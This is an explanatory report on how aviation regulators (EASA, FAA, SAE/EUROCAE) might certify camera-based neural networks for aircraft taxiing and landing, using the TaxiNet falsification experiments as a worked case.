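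Coverage measures, which record how much of the code the tests have run, are also not meaningful for neural networks. Level C requires tests to run every statement. A single image does that for a typical network, because every image runs the same loops. Julian and colleagues' small network has 32 hidden units. If each can be on or off, there are about 4.3 billion possible patterns, and statement coverage doesn't distinguish between them.

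The requirements are also hard to write in full. "Estimate the distance to the painted centerline" is clear to a person, but nobody can list the pixel patterns that count as a painted centerline, so the training images define them instead. A training set without afternoon shadows is therefore much like an incomplete requirement, and a conventional review of the written requirements wouldn't reveal the omission.

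Conventional practice doesn't assign a failure probability to software. Probability targets apply to events such as a broken sensor, while the assurance level covers design errors. A network is wrong on some images even when every part works as built. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they define safety through performance thresholds and accepted errors. In practice, the applicant needs both an orderly development process and measured error rates.

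### Binding rules, accepted methods and drafts

The binding rules are the general airworthiness regulations, which apply to a neural network as they do to any other equipment. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and amends the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026). The detailed aviation requirements based on it are still proposals.

When a design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the authority can write a special condition that applies only to that project. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already using special conditions to apply its first two AI concept papers to certification projects.

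An accepted means of compliance is a method that the authority has agreed to in advance. DO-178C has this status in Europe and the United States. Applicants don't have to use such a method. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA accepted a new industry standard for small aircraft and that manufacturers can still propose alternatives.

The standard most likely to apply to neural networks is SAE International's ARP6983, which is also called ED-324 by EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The two organizations have had a joint committee since 2019. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what the new standard would need. A first ballot in 2025 brought about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited more between 1 August and mid-September through its *Open Consultation for ED-324*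 (2025). The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June.

ED-324 was not published in June, and EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in an annual report issued that month. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked examples as due in June 2027. After publication, the authorities must still recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance.

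Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA put a proposed Issue 3 out for comment until 12 August 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and systems that may run without a person present.

The formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September 2026. The notice contains general requirements for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will apply them to particular areas of aviation.

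The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods, not a means of compliance. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) likewise recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined operational design domain (ODD).

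### What an applicant would have to show

EASA's concept paper sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the AI only assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A network that steers while a pilot watches the runway would be Level 2.

The concept paper also limits how critical the system may be. EASA will initially not accept networks trained on labelled examples, as TaxiNet was, at level A or B. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE sets the same limit for airborne systems, so an applicant can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C.

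Within these limits, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result meets its requirements. The first step is to define where the system will work. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the part that contains the network. For taxiing, the operational domain might be paved runways by day, while the ODD would also cover the height of the sun, the camera's exposure and the aircraft's distance from the centerline. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, so the developer has to work out how to link the two domains to each other and to the network.

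The data then have to represent the whole operational design domain (ODD), including combinations of conditions. Even a set of 100,000 images could cover every sun height and every heading but have none that combine low sun with a large heading error. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its 2025 proposal also requires traceable data, quality controls and independence between the training and test sets.

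The applicant must also give a quantified limit on how much worse the network could do in operation than in development, called a generalization bound. The simplest kind needs a test set that played no part in training. If the network makes a large error on a share e of n independent test images, its long-run share of large errors is, with 95% confidence, at most

e + √(3 / (2n))

For an error share of 1% on 10,000 images, the bound is 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. But successive images from one run are far from independent. If the 10,000 images come from only 100 taxi runs, n is closer to 100 and the bound is about 13%. The bound also assumes that the test images come from the same conditions as operation.

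A second kind of bound uses the errors on the training images and accounts for every network that training could have produced. Two million weights of 32 bits each can encode 2^64,000,000 networks. In the simplest version of this bound, the 3 in the formula becomes about 44 million, so even with no errors in training, the bound drops below 100% only after more than 22 million independent images. Sharper versions exist, but the calculation shows why a test set that the developers haven't touched is valuable.

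EASA asks for stability in both the training and the trained network. Repeating the training with slightly different data should produce similar networks, and small changes in the trained network's input should cause only small changes in its output. A separate objective covers robustness in adverse conditions, which for a taxiing camera would include rain, glare and a dirty lens.

Explainability also has two audiences. Engineers, investigators and the authority need to know what in an image leads to an estimate and where the network stops being reliable, while pilots need an explanation they can use within seconds. For pilots, a taxiing system could draw the centerline on the camera image where its estimates place it. If the estimate were wrong by 2 m, they would see the drawn line beside the painted one.

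After approval, the operator has to keep monitoring the network. EASA's 2025 proposal includes measurable performance indicators, records that investigators can use and checks for gradual changes in performance. The network must not learn during operation. Engineers can retrain it offline, but the new version has to go through a controlled change process.

### The TaxiNet record as evidence

A falsification campaign produces material for several of these demands, though each item leaves something for the applicant to add.

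| Result of the campaign | What it supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter ranges | Definition of the ODD | Proof that ranges and probabilities match real operation |
| Counterexamples | Better requirements, gaps in the data | A link to a hazard and a recorded resolution for each |
| Cause analysis | Explainability for engineers and the authority | Confirmation across many failures, and information for pilots |
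| Retests after a repair | Verification | New test cases, an independent tester and a frozen network |
| Maps of failure regions | Operating limits and monitoring in service | Confirmation with real recordings |

TaxiNet was an experiment, and Fremont and colleagues never submitted it for approval. Reviewing their published results against certification requirements is still a good way to see how far such work goes toward meeting them.

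The reviewer would probably prefer the Scenic program to a written description such as "daylight in moderate rain", because it states the exact ranges of six parameters and anyone can draw test cases from it. But its ranges don't come from records of where aircraft taxi, and it leaves out wind, date and traffic. The applicant would also have to exclude the runway crossing from the ODD or solve the problem there.

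As published, the original training data would fail the coverage requirement because the paper doesn't establish what light conditions they covered. The retrained networks are easier to defend because their general training images came from the same program as the test conditions, so the applicant could count the images for each combination of time, cloud and position. However, images that cover the program's conditions don't necessarily cover those at a real airport.

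The reviewer would next compare the tests with the requirement. The published pass rates use the weaker "eventually" formula, so the rise from 55% to 86% does not show compliance with Boeing's requirement. The applicant would need a second set of runs that start near the line and are scored with the stricter formula.

There is also no requirement for the network itself. In EASA's worked example of a landing system, the requirements constrain the distribution of errors over sequences of images. For TaxiNet, a perception contract that also limits how long an error may last could serve the same purpose. The published scores don't show whether the network would meet such a contract, since they give only the result for the whole loop.

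The first campaign produced roughly 1,800 counterexamples. In conventional projects, developers write a problem report for each fault and either correct it or argue that it is tolerable. Writing 1,800 separate reports would not be useful, so developers would group the runs by cause. Fremont and colleagues identified shadows, dim mornings and the crossing as causes but did not count how many failures each one explains, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the three account for nearly all the failures or only half.

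The TaxiNet shadow experiment is probably the best evidence in the record. EASA wants explainability partly to establish causal relationships between a model's input and output, and switching off the shadows established one directly. EASA's landing example uses saliency maps for this purpose, but they are weaker evidence. The experiment used only one starting position, so the applicant would have to repeat it from many others. The experiment also doesn't provide a way to warn a pilot that a shadow is misleading the network.

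The closed-loop retests come closest to what engineers normally call verification. But they used only one network per training set, so they don't show whether training gives the same behaviour each time. The landing system's developers repeated the training on varied subsets of the data. An applicant seeking certification for TaxiNet could do the same and run the test campaign on every resulting network.

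A certification project would also need testers who are independent of the developers, as the Berkeley team was when it tested Boeing's own network. The published numbers, however, come from a network that the Berkeley team trained, tested, diagnosed and retrained itself. In EASA's landing example, separate groups produced the training and test data, and nobody labelled the test set until the test phase. For taxiing, a second team could write its own Scenic program from the ODD and keep it from the developers until they had frozen the network.

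All this evidence comes from simulations in X-Plane. A reviewer could still accept the counterexamples as reasons to change the design, but should give the successful runs much less credit until the applicant has compared the network's errors on simulated and real images.

### When the test tools need approval too

A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a step that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. When engineers use VerifAI to find failures, they can check its output by rerunning each counterexample and inspecting the path. A bug in the search may waste time, but it can make an unsafe aircraft look safe only if someone relies on the search having been thorough.

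If the applicant claims credit for the successful runs, the same bug becomes dangerous because it can make the network look safer than it is. This would happen if a scoring program applied the printed formulas without their absolute-value bars, or if a log recorded light rain that X-Plane never drew.

DO-178C has five tool qualification levels. The lightest, TQL-5, covers tools that can fail to detect an error but can't introduce one. The user writes down what the tool must do and tests that it does it, without needing the tool's source code. For the scoring program, the tests could use a few hundred invented paths with known scores, including some on the negative side of the line. For X-Plane, one requirement might be that pavement looks wet whenever the rain setting is above zero. Testing this would have revealed the problem with light rain.

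X-Plane also supplies training images, so a fault in it can end up in the network. If a reviewer treated the simulator as a tool that can put an error into level C software, it would need TQL-3, which requires evidence about how its makers developed it. A commercial flight simulator is unlikely to come with such evidence.

EASA's landing example suggests a way around this. The developers trained their network with TensorFlow, an open-source software library, but claimed only minimal credit for the training environment. They did most of the verification on the finished model in the environment where it would run. An applicant with a taxiing network could treat X-Plane in the same way if the final verification used images from another source, preferably a real camera. If X-Plane supplies both the training and the verification images, an error such as a shadow drawn too dark or too light affects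 both, and the tests can't expose it.

EASA's 2026 paper states a similar principle for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Under that principle, the image surrogates in the safety proofs would need qualification if an applicant relied on them, because the proofs depend on images that nobody has compared one by one with the camera's. SYSAI's response model would need less qualification if engineers used it only to choose the next run and took the result from the simulator.

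Qualifying a simulator can show that it meets its specification, but an applicant also needs evidence that the simulator is realistic. For example, qualification can show that X-Plane draws a shadow where its specification requires one, even if the specification is wrong about how dark a real shadow is.

### Approvals so far

No camera-based neural network appears to be approved to steer or land a passenger aircraft. The project closest to approval may be a system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

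It is unclear whether EASA certified the traffic detection system. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI that assists pilots as something the industry is exploring and names no approved product, though a general paper might not mention one. Certification would in any case be a limited precedent for steering, because pilots can still look out of the window and use their other equipment if the system misses traffic, whereas a wrong steering estimate immediately moves their own aircraft.

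Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also lists visual landing among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. The landing system in EASA's concept paper comes from Daedalean, whose system flew in Florida in 2021, and the example shows what evidence an applicant might offer. Daedalean describes the network and its training, repeats the training to check that the results are stable, and tests the network on runways used in training and on new ones. The system estimates its own uncertainty and disables its output when the uncertainty is high or the image is unlike the training data. It also records the output of other sensors for comparison.

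A reviewer would probably question some weaknesses in the example. The main evidence for robustness in adverse conditions is a set of saliency maps and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the position estimate, but neither measures how the network performs in heavy rain. The flight tests also used uncertified graphics processors. EASA presents the example as a partial application of its guidance, so it demonstrates the method but is not an approval.

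Boeing's experimental automatic taxi system, described in the same concept paper, is a poor precedent for TaxiNet. The system receives spoken instructions from ground control, reads them back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it. It detects obstacles with lidar, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them. Two pilots monitor the system and can take over at any time. A reviewer would have to assess many functions besides following a centerline, and the description gives no error rates for any of them.

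### Whether networks can take on high-criticality functions

The strongest argument against approval at level A or B is that nobody yet knows how to produce the required evidence. Testing can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in 10 million hours, the simple generalization bounds are far too loose, and no proof covers everything a real camera might record. EASA gives much the same reason for its ceiling, saying that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels don't exist yet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran until September 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

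The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects on principle as well. In Halldale's article, it says that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track how they make decisions, and argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other equipment. Limiting AI to less critical functions is consistent with these demands, but letting a network steer by itself, even under supervision, probably isn't.

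Supporters of approval can answer that authorities have never required tests to prove the failure rate of conventional software. Authorities accept a rigorous process instead, and they could do the same for networks once the process has a record of working. EASA plans to revisit its ceiling as experience grows. The objection about missing proofs is also weaker for small networks with a few numerical inputs, which are much easier to check than camera networks. Kouvaros and colleagues could check an eight-input landing network in less than a second per query.

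Another answer is to base the safety argument on a trusted monitor, so that the network doesn't need the highest assurance level. In conventional equipment, an independent backup can already justify a lower level for the main component. EASA's concept paper doesn't yet allow this reduction for the parts of a machine-learning constituent. If a wrong turn would be hazardous on a large aircraft, the network would therefore still count as level B, however good the monitor is. The rule seems to be a precaution that could later be relaxed. It protects against a monitor that fails on the same images as the network, but it is harder to justify when the monitor uses GPS and only has to keep the aircraft away from the runway edge.

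Forecasts of when approval will come vary. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect Level 2 systems to be approved before 2035. This is his account of EASA's view, and individual projects could be approved sooner through special conditions.

The level a taxiing network needs depends on the hazard assessment. If an applicant can show that a departure at walking or jogging speed is at worst major, because the system limits the speed and keeps clear of obstacles and active runways, level C is enough, and the current guidance allows it. At 25 knots beside parked aircraft, the same network could need level B, in which case it could not be approved under that guidance. Limiting the speed may therefore help an early application more than retraining the network again, although the network would still have to meet the level C targets,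 which TaxiNet missed by a wide margin.
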